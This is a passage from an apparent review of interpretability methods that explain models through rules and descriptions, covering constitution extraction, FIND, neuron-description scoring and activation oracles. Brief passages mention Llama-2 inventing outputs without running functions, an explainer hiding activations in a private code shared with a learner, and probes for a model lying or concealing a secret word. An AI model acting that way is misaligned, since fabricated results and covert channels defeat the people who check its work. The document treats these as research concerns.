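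This second version raised accuracy from 71.2% to 76.2% on comparisons where one answer was clearly better. On ordinary harmlessness data, accuracy stayed about the same (60.65% before, 60.75% after). Henneking and Beger also tested a constitution of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, which scored 56.6% on the same harmlessness data. The extracted principles therefore added about four percentage points there, and the rest of the accuracy came from chance and the simulator's existing criteria for harmlessness.

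A list of principles, or constitution, also needs a way to resolve conflicts, such as when one principle favours short answers and another favours detail. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, kept the principles the same and changed how they were combined. A language model that read the whole constitution agreed with a majority vote of the principles on only 73% of comparisons. The language model was more accurate, at 64.5% against 60.7%, but it could have achieved this by adding criteria of its own, which would make the constitution a worse explanation. Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they picked the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for one model run twice.

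Clifford and colleagues added a revision step to the original algorithm. Their version, ICAI+, tests each candidate principle on up to 100 comparisons. In most set-ups it drops a principle that is right less than 55% of the time. If a principle is right between 55% and 65% of the time, ICAI+ gives a language model examples of where it worked and failed, and the model rewrites it. With the new principles, majority voting reached 64.6% accuracy and the language model 65.5%. The overall gain in accuracy is small, but majority voting, which anyone can check by counting, is now nearly as accurate as the language model.

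Small decision trees did a little worse than voting, at 62.3%. Clifford and colleagues proved that a tree computing an exact majority of d votes needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves, or 32,768 for 31 principles. Trepan's M-of-N conditions would avoid needing so many leaves, since a single node can test for "at least 16 of these 31".

### More formal rules

Several studies from 2026 use stricter kinds of rule, which leave less room for interpretation. In *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*, Wang (2026) combined a language model with a regression tree to study customer-service dialogues about refunds and returns. The language model proposed ten attributes for describing a dialogue, such as how complete the identity check is, and ten for describing a reply, such as how much attention it gives to verifying the order. It then scored each attribute from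 0 to 4. Wang fitted a linear formula (ridge regression) to 60 dialogues to predict the reply's attributes from the dialogue's.

A tree three levels deep approximated this formula, and each of its seven paths became an English rule. Each rule took its conditions from the tests along the path and its instructions from the scores at the end. For instance, a score from 2 to 3 meant the reply should give the attribute clear attention. Here, the language model supplies the named inputs that Trepan needed.

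A language model wrote acceptable replies in 29 of 30 dialogues when it followed the seven rules and in 28 when it had a basic prompt. Wang does not claim that the rules are reliably better. An earlier wording of the rules succeeded in only 18 dialogues, compared with 25 for the basic prompt, so the wording mattered far more than what the tree had learned. The same model wrote and graded the replies.

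The study is also weak evidence about explanation. The tree captured 69% of the variation in the formula's predictions, but Wang measured this on the same 60 dialogues used to build the tree. The formula itself also predicted poorly. When Wang used it to rank the real reply among 15 candidates, it scored 0.284 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly below the 0.288 scored by predicting the same average profile for every dialogue.

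*Causality by Abstraction* (Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan, 2026) applies a method called ruleXplain to two simulators. One calculates how an epidemic spreads given the rates of testing, and the other calculates a supermarket's electricity use given the weather. The method starts with a curve the simulator has produced, such as 100 days of infections, and searches for 20 different inputs that give nearly the same curve. Features those inputs share are plausible causes of the curve. A clustering program picks a few representative inputs, and GPT-4.1 writes rules from them in a fixed vocabulary, with seven words for input trends (such as "SlowRise") and five for phases of the output (such as "PeakFormation").

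GPT-4.1 doesn't see the names of the variables, so it can't simply rely on what it learned about epidemics in training. With the names restored, the first of its six epidemic rules is that if testing of people with symptoms stays low and testing of people without symptoms rises slowly over days 0 to 14, infections start to grow between days 15 and 29. GPT-4.1 then writes a new input that follows the rules, and the simulator runs it. If the result differs too much from the original curve, GPT-4.1 revises the rules and tries again.

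The error fell over successive rounds. Inputs written with the rules came closer to the target curve than inputs written without them, and deliberately wrong rules made the match much worse. But even without rules, the peaks and declines came at about the right time. Biswas and colleagues suspect that the simulator's fixed settings, such as the infection rate, largely determine the timing. If so, a rule that links a peak to a particular pattern of testing may get the date right for the wrong reason. The rules also refer to specific days on one infection curve, although they carried over reasonably well to two others. For the supermarket, the input and output periods overlap almost completely, so those rules describe things that happen together rather than a cause with a delayed effect. People also added some of the constraints by hand between rounds.

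*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) expresses rules as programs, which a computer can check exactly. The study looked at wrong answers to ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a Gemini model received the correct program and made 15 attempts at editing it, changing up to two, four or eight lines. A computer ran every edited program and kept only those that reproduced the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on larger grids.

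After excluding near misses and copied grids, the programs reproduced 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts by people. They did about as well on language models' errors. They reproduced 54% of the errors made by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort and 63% at low effort, and just over half of those made by Qwen3.5-27B. Using a language model to guide the search helped a lot. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the guided search reproduced 52% of people's errors, compared with 26% when LeGris and colleagues tried all 16.7 million possible single-line changes, which took about 16 hours on 52 processor cores.

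Many of the errors looked like shortcuts. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and every other shape blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that colours the rightmost shape red instead, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. Programs for wrong answers were 19% shorter on average than the correct programs. Because the editing procedure could only shorten programs, LeGris and colleagues ran it on correct answers as a control, which shortened those programs by only 5%.

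A program can reproduce an answer without being the rule behind it. Half of the reproduced errors had two or more matching programs. When LeGris and colleagues planted 148 errors with known causes and allowed enough edits, they found a matching program for all but one, but they recovered the exact program they had planted in only about two-thirds of cases. Each program also accounts for only one answer. As with a rule about the comment moderator, it has to be checked against more answers from the same person or model before we can infer much about how that person or model reasons.

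### Explainers that run their own experiments

An agent (a language model that can run code and act on the results) can choose which inputs to try. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions that tests how well agents infer rules this way. The researchers wrote the functions, so they know the correct answers. Some functions are numeric, such as a sine wave or a straight line with noise. Others change a string, for example by reversing a word and replacing a letter. The rest use a language model to imitate parts of a neural network, either by scoring how strongly a word relates to a concept or by looking up a fact. Some functions behave differently for one subset of inputs. For example, one returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America.

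The agent can only run the function and read the output. Given a function that detected road transport, GPT-4 began with "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". Only "car" scored high, at 0.98. It then tried other vehicles and found that "bus" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost zero. It concluded that the function detects ground transportation vehicles. This is nearly right but too broad, because it includes trains, and GPT-4 had already seen that "train" scored low.

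GPT-4 made a worse mistake with a numeric function that falls from 9.7 to 0.7, mostly between inputs of 4 and 8. It tested every whole number from −50 to 50, which was more than enough, but misread the results and wrote that the fall happens between −6 and 0.

Schwettmann and colleagues scored code by running it. They scored most written descriptions by giving a judge model the description and three input-output pairs, then asking it to pick the pair that fitted. Only one pair came from the real function, so guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 wrote accurate code for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions, but its descriptions of string functions scored 82% with the judge. The judge can pick the right pair using a description that is too vague to run as code. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

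They also compared agents to language models that saw only a fixed set of ten examples, and to agents that started from those ten examples and then ran their own tests. The table gives the judge's scores.

| Explainer and type of function | Fixed examples | Own experiments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concepts | 89% | 56% | 89% |
| GPT-4, facts | 74% | 78% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5, concepts | 81% | 39% | 88% |
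| GPT-3.5, facts | 64% | 37% | 68% |

Agents did badly on concepts because they tended to start with everyday words. If the function detects *The New York Times* or arachnids, "apple", "dog" and "car" all score near zero, and the agent learns almost nothing about where to look next. The fixed examples had an unfair advantage here because two of the ten related to the concept, and all ten came from a list written by people who knew the answer. For facts, GPT-4 did best with both the fixed examples and its own tests, probably because the examples showed the general relation and it could use further tests to find the exceptions.

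These scores are for models from 2023, so they are well out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The weakest model in the study, Llama-2, often invented a function's output without running it. A better agent will misread fewer results, but it still has to find an input that gets a response before it can test anything.

MAIA (the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), released in 2024, does the same job for image models. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives the instructions for one version. The agent can fetch the real images that produce the target's strongest response, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones and measure the response to each. Under these instructions, it should run small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

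A successor called SAIA adds a test of the agent's conclusion. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) used it in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* to find out what image models rely on besides the object they are supposed to recognise. Once the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes two sets of image prompts. Both include the object, but only one includes the attribute that the agent identified. An image generator turns the prompts into pictures, and the target scores them. If the scores for the two sets do not clearly differ, the agent checks which pictures went against its prediction and starts another round of experiments.

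In one run, the agent's first explanation was that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational surroundings. In the test pictures, the model scored bears highest when a child was playing with them, whether or not they were in a classroom. The agent then narrowed its explanation to interaction with a child.

Li and colleagues built 130 models with known habits of this kind. Each combined an object detector with a detector for some attribute, and lowered the score when the attribute was missing. One recognised suits more readily when a woman wore them. The agent, which ran on the now rather old Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generally improved with each round and usually stopped after two to four. It also found habits in widely used models. CLIP, which matches images to text, recognised teachers partly by classroom backgrounds. A version of YOLOv8 trained to detect objects for self-driving cars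 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, which is worrying because people also cross elsewhere.

### Samples and experiments

Most photographs of teachers show a classroom, so a model that detects classrooms and one that detects people teaching will give the same answer on nearly all of them. An agent can tell the two apart by requesting a picture of a teacher on a beach and testing the model on it. A fixed sample can also miss rare cases. If one comment in a thousand is a joking insult with no emoji, a sample of 300 comments has a 74% chance of containing none.

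Choosing inputs systematically also helps find small exceptions. The stretch where a numeric FIND function departs from its usual rule can be as short as 5 units in a range from −128 to 128. Twenty random inputs would miss a stretch of 10 units 45% of the time. Testing every fifth number takes 52 inputs and can't miss even the shortest stretch. Comments can't be sampled at regular intervals like this, so an agent that tests text needs some idea of what to try.

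Real data are often the best source of ideas for what to test, as the FIND results suggest. In the moderation example, nobody would have thought to test emojis without first noticing that nine insults had oddly been approved. Real data also show how often an exception applies. An experiment with ten comments of each kind can't show this, because it gives the same result whether the exception affects a tenth of the site's comments or one in a million.

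Invented inputs can contain unintended changes that affect the target's output. An image generator that moves a teacher to a beach may also change the lighting and the clothes. This is a milder form of Trepan's problem with impossible patients. Similarly, a language model writing serious insults with a laughing emoji might make them gentler than real ones. Adding the emoji to real rejected comments, and changing nothing else, would be a better test.

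## How are the parts inside a model described by rules?

An explainer that can only run the comment moderator has to guess which comments to try. If it can also read the moderator's activations, it can pick one neuron, collect the passages that activate it most and describe what they have in common. This produces a rule about one part of the network, such as "this neuron is active on insults", but does not establish which comments the network rejects.

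### Explain, simulate, score

OpenAI made a routine of this in its 2023 study of GPT-2, in which GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 passages and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most. The score is the correlation between the activations that GPT-4 predicted from its description and the real ones:

ρ = Σ (s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √[Σ (s_t − s̄)² × Σ (a_t − ā)²]

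s_t is the predicted activation at token t, a_t is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages. Suppose a neuron's real activations on "You are such an idiot" are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 9. A simulator given the description "insulting nouns" might predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which scores 0.99. Given "second-person pronouns", it might predict 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which scores −0.28.

A description can predict when a neuron is active and still miss what the neuron contributes to the output. OpenAI had a more expensive test for that, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 runs:

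ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is how far GPT-2's output probabilities move from their normal values when the neuron's activations are replaced with the predicted ones, and D(average) is how far they move when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the fixed average score 0. OpenAI found that the correlation between predicted and actual activations was a reasonable substitute for this score, and mostly used that correlation.

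The choice of passages also affects the score. Most neurons are rarely active, so a handful of random passages may contain no activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated from a mix of random passages and passages that activate the neuron strongly.

The vast majority of neurons had descriptions that scored badly. More than 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting". In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147. The researchers then looked for weighted combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, by repeatedly writing a description and adjusting the weights to fit the simulator's predictions. These combinations averaged 0.718. Scores fell in deeper layers, and fell sharply when the target was a larger model. These results reflect the explainer models available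 in 2023, when GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did.

### Taking the descriptions literally

Even the highest-scoring of these descriptions contained many errors. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8 and read each as a strict claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

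The researchers tested each description in two ways. First, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. The neuron was active on 64% of these words and phrases (precision). Then the researchers searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged that only 50% of them fitted the description (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

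A description of a neuron can earn a high score even when part of it is wrong. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten passages, five of them random, and the error appears only if one of those five contains "2001". If one passage in 10,000 does, the chance of seeing the error is about 0.05%. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing test sentences for every part of the description.

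Their test is harsh in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero as active. OpenAI had claimed only that its high-scoring descriptions accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Both results can be true if the descriptions fit the strong activations but not the weak ones.

The second test was causal. GPT-2 correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, then replacing its value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues tried such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, using many neurons at once and choosing them by their descriptions. On most tasks this had about the same effect as swapping neurons chosen at random, though number neurons did somewhat better.

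Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept in the test inputs had far more effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of these produced 80% of the total effect. So GPT-2 does use such neurons, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer.

Some descriptions were also too vague to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's contained the phrase "related to". For example, it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes mozzarella, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts any activity on a question mark.

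### Cheaper scores

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. The pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, uses easier questions. It was built for features from sparse autoencoders, which are inactive on nearly all text, so the main task is to predict whether a feature is active at all.

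In detection, a language model reads the description and a passage, then predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some words in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on those words. Surprisal scoring measures whether the description helps a language model predict the passages where the feature is active. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the description and the passages into lists of numbers, then checks whether the description is closer to the passages where the feature is active than to the others.

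The table gives the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features. The first three methods use Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The last column gives the rank correlation between each score and people's ratings of 81 descriptions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Cost | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
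| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not estimated | 0.34 |

Fuzzing cost less than simulation and matched human judgement more closely. Writing the descriptions costs even less, about $200 for a million features, so most of the money goes to checking them.

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it could still do well at fuzzing because it picks out the right word in every active passage. Detection would expose the mistake if the test includes passages with an ordinary "stop". The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't".

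An explainer's mistakes depend partly on the examples it is given. When given only a feature's strongest activations, it wrote concise, specific descriptions that failed on weaker ones. When given examples from the whole range, it wrote descriptions that covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. If a study uses only the strongest examples to both write and score descriptions, its scores won't reveal the first problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in such scores, so a 0.8 in one study may not mean the same as a 0.8 in another.

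Some features are hard to describe by the text that activates them. The EleutherAI pipeline found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such features the pipeline has a fifth method, intervention scoring. It strengthens the feature while the model writes, then measures how much the probability a language model assigns to the description rises when it is given the altered text instead of the normal text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some features that seem meaningless may just need to be described by their effects.

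### Rules from attention heads

Friedman and colleagues extracted symbolic rules from the weights of GPT-2 small's attention heads instead of from example passages. At each token, a head assigns an attention weight to that token and every earlier one. These attention weights add up to 1, and the head combines information from the tokens in proportion to them. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and asked which input features turn on a given output feature.

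Two numbers answer most of this. The attention score of a pair of features measures how strongly a current token with feature q draws on an earlier token with feature k. The value score measures how much feature k then raises or lowers the output feature u:

attn(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

value(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

The vectors d_q, d_k and u are the directions of the three features, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's weights. When the attention score and the value score are both positive, they give a skip-gram rule, so called because any number of words can come between the two words in the rule. For example, one first-layer feature is active on "then" when "If" came earlier. The value score of "If" is 0.139, and its attention score with "then" is 0.132. This pair explains most of what the feature does.

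An absence rule needs a second earlier feature, the distractor, which has a higher attention score than k and a negative value score. In the rule about "speaks" and "English", suppose a text mentions Vancouver, and at the word "speaks" the head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Vancouver" and the rest on words that have no effect. If Vancouver's value score is 1, the "English" feature gets 0.8. If the text also mentions Montreal, with a value score of −0.2, "Montreal" takes 0.5 of the attention and leaves 0.4 for "Vancouver", so the feature gets 0.4 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

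An explainer that reads only the 20 strongest passages for this feature will see Vancouver, Toronto and Calgary, and will reasonably write the rule "'speaks' after the name of a Canadian city". Scoring is unlikely to correct this rule, because random passages almost never contain both "Montreal" and "speaks".

Friedman and colleagues found real rules like the illustrative Montreal one. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, on "com" after "://", unless the address contains "twitter". The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, so almost all of its suppressing effect comes from taking attention away from "://". When the researchers inserted a distractor word into real passages between one and four times, the activation of first-layer features fell further with each copy. Most features have a distractor, and distractors become more common in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of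 the passages that match a skip-gram rule also contain its distractor, so distractors matter in practice.

Counting rules come from the same competition. If some words raise a feature and others lower it, the result can depend on which appear more often. A head can also respond to how often a single word appears. For example, one first-layer feature was more active when "games" appeared several times. Friedman and colleagues found only a few rules of this type.

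The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs. To narrow these down, the method takes the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. It then ranks the remaining 10,000 pairs in one of two ways. Weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores and needs no text. Gradient-based ranking attaches a multiplier to each pair, runs the head on a small set of passages and calculates how much the output feature would change if the multiplier changed.

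The final description is a list of the top-ranked rules, and it predicts that the feature is active if any of them matches. Longer lists approximated the feature better. Gradient-based ranking needed fewer rules to reach higher recall (the share of active cases caught), but its precision was lower. The F1 score generally fell in deeper layers, while the number of rules needed rose. Precision is probably overstated in every layer, because few of the random inactive passages would have triggered a false match.

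First-layer rules are also much easier to read, because their terms are words. In later layers, each term is a feature that needs its own description, and the method ignores the layers of neurons in between. The method also assumes that one feature per token decides the outcome. A rule of the form "If ... then" cannot express the distance between the two words, which might raise a feature when they are close together and have no effect when they are 200 words apart.

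### Descriptions written by agents

Most of the descriptions so far came from a single look at a set of examples. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, an agent instead gathers a feature's strong and moderate activations, forms a hypothesis, writes passages that should and should not activate the feature, and changes the feature's strength to see how the output changes. This costs between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so describing the 30 million features of Gemma Scope would cost between $12 million and $51 million.

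Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, the experts. In November 2026 they reported that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at every step raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. They therefore focused on strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range.

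Each neuron's strong activations were then sorted into modes, according to which other neurons cause the activity and which ones it affects. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Four tests checked the descriptions:

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and decided whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
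- **Mode classification.** This tested how well the judge could tell a neuron's modes apart.
- **Simulation.** The researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's output, and then put simulated activations in its place. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the damage that a simulation could possibly repair.
- **Input synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

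Simulation is the most convincing of the four, because it measures the neuron's effect on the output, as OpenAI's ablation score did. Input synthesis is good evidence that the description names something that activates the neuron, although the neuron may respond to other things too. Detection against random text is an easy test. The description "American states" would score well for the Colorado neuron, since few random passages mention any state, so passages about Utah would be a better test.

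The focus on strong activations also avoids the cases where Huang and colleagues' strict test is hardest to pass. Goodfire justifies this focus by saying that weak activations hardly affect the loss. But the loss is an average over a lot of text, so a small rise could come from the model getting much worse on a few kinds of text.

Even a good description of when a neuron is active can leave out its purpose. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for the fourth Gospel's author and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A list of the neuron's inputs looks like an unrelated mix of scripture and hacking. An existing automated description of when it is active does not mention "John".

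### Neurons or learned features?

In 2024 the evidence favoured learned features over neurons. The EleutherAI pipeline scored the features much higher, even when it counted only the most active neurons on each token. The usual explanation was that a neuron serves several unrelated functions, which a sparse autoencoder can separate.

Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. By its most generous measure, the OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In many of the apparent mixtures, the essay argues, the jobs grew out of one another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally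 "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Whether that is one job or three is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata says the percentages depend on such choices.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is a learned replacement for a layer of neurons, with only a few features active at a time. In 13 published transcoders, many features were near copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, these copies made up 37.1% of the features and 82.8% of the activity. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, the near copies reappeared, while the other features varied much more. If a feature disappears on retraining, its description may have more to do with the transcoder than with the target model.

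Neurons still did worse than transcoder features on some tests. Their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret, but they did noticeably worse when the test covered the full range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for parts that respond to 1,500 particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was active on its phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Learned features are therefore the better choice for an auditor investigating one rare phrase, at least in models of this type. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a newer mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the best neuron was active on its phrase 20.1% of the time.

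Researchers also disagree about how many neurons someone would have to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire's figures on weak activations come from one model and leave out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The paper also measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear description, nobody could read all the descriptions for even one token.

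Descriptions can be useful without being complete. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly and their effects on the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

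### From the parts to the whole

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested whether descriptions of a model's parts could replace the parts themselves. They replaced one layer of a language model with a transcoder and had a language model describe the transcoder's features. They then replaced all the features' real activations with a simulator's predictions, based on each feature's description and the surrounding text. The model's loss rose about as much as when they replaced the layer's output with zeros, which suggests that the descriptions did not capture what the layer does. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder.

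Small errors may explain much of this. Suppose a layer has 131,000 features, of which 50 are active on a given token, and the simulator wrongly marks an inactive feature as active 1% of the time. The simulator will add about 1,300 false activations to the 50 real ones. A description that looks excellent in a test on 100 passages can be far too inaccurate to run alongside 130,000 others. Goodfire's result is newer and better, but it comes from simulating one neuron while the rest of the network runs normally, so these errors could not build up.

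More accurate descriptions would still leave out how the parts work together. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The description "full stops" is true either way. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responded to Goodfire by returning to an original aim of this research, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen.

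Suppose an engineer has perfect descriptions of two neurons in the comment moderator, one active on insults and the other on laughing emojis. The engineer still can't tell what the moderator will do with an insult that includes a laughing emoji, because that depends on how later layers combine the two signals. The moderator might approve the comment or reject it as mockery, and both descriptions would be true either way.

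## How is a second model trained to read the target's activations?

A single activation in a late layer of the comment moderator may already reflect how the network has combined the insult with the laughing emoji. An explainer that could read this activation as a whole would not have to work out how thousands of separately described neurons fit together. Ordinary language models are poor at reading activations, so researchers train them to do it. Choosing the training data is difficult because nobody has a set of activations with correct descriptions.

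In 2022, a contributor to an online forum suggested a way to train an explainer without correct descriptions. The explainer would describe what the target did, and a third model, the learner, would read the description and try to imitate the target. The explainer would earn a reward when its description helped. Another contributor objected that such training rewards copying more than explaining. The explainer could hide the target's activation in its description, and the learner could then do the task exactly as the target does. Starting from a pretrained language model might make the descriptions look like English, but the words could still have meanings that only the explainer and learner share.

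The proposer answered that the learner would face new tasks without the explanation, so an explainer that gave away the answers would gain little. *Evaluating Explanations* (2022) uses the same safeguard. It scores explanations by how much they help a student model learn to simulate a teacher, and the student sees them only during training. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) also adjusts the explanations so that students simulate the teacher better.

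However, withholding the explanation doesn't make it readable. A learner might also improve by studying raw activations during training. An explainer could copy the activation in a private code, or copy the text that the target was reading. Later systems discourage such copying in quite different ways.

### Questions with known answers

Researchers can train the second model on questions whose answers they already know and reward only the correct answer. In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) trained phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to read activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted Llama with examples that led it to complain about a film, for instance, and recorded its activations at every fourth layer. Phi-2's prompt contained a yes-or-no question, which it could not answer by copying, and a row of placeholder tokens. The researchers replaced the placeholders'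 initial lists of numbers with Llama's activations, which phi-2 then processed as if they were words.

Costarelli and colleagues trained phi-2 on questions about sentiment, emotion and language, then tested whether it could tell that Llama was lying. When trained only on sentiment in film reviews, phi-2 was right about 75% of the time. Adding the emotion and language questions lowered its accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. Each figure averages only two runs. What phi-2 learned can carry over to a new kind of question, but not reliably.

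LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains the explainer to answer open-ended questions about the target. The target is given an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and then holds a conversation. A model that can read the instruction writes answers to questions about the target's behaviour, and the explainer learns to give the same answers from the target's activations. One such question is "What is the assistant's tone?", and the answer might be "Formal and professional".

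Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, turned this into a general-purpose reader. Their explainer, the oracle, starts as a copy of the target. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

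h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector. If h has length 50 and v has length 400, v is scaled down to length 50 before the addition. The oracle can therefore accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without manual rescaling.

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

- LatentQA's questions about the target's instructions
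- yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive
- ordinary text, where the oracle receives between 1 and 20 consecutive activations and predicts up to 20 of the tokens just before or after them

Text prediction needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. But predicting the earlier tokens trains the oracle to recover the target's input, which is one of the two kinds of copying and is called text inversion. An oracle that can do this may reconstruct the text and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Even so, when Karvonen and colleagues held the total at 400,000 examples, training on a mixture with 60% text prediction gave better results on most tests than training on questions alone.

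Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle could do more than recover text by asking it about information that was only in the target's weights. Other researchers had fine-tuned (further trained) 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without using it. An oracle trained on the original Gemma named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then prompted them with only a person's name. On questions such as the person's favourite food or sport, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained oracles. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. These scores are low, but text inversion can't explain them because the answers were not in the prompt.

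Some of the oracles' errors probably come from their training questions. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out that LatentQA questions are often about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, which teaches the oracle to guess. For their replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The oracle receives activations from the first part only. Claude also tries to choose questions that the text of the first part does not answer, so recovering that text should not be enough to answer them.

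The new questions alone raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Other changes, such as feeding in five neighbouring layers at once, raised it to 0.435. On one set of narrow tasks, however, the oracles never outperformed a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a single property, even with extra training. Unlike a probe, an oracle can take a new question without new training, but someone has to think of the question, and its wording may suggest an answer.

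### A short list of concepts

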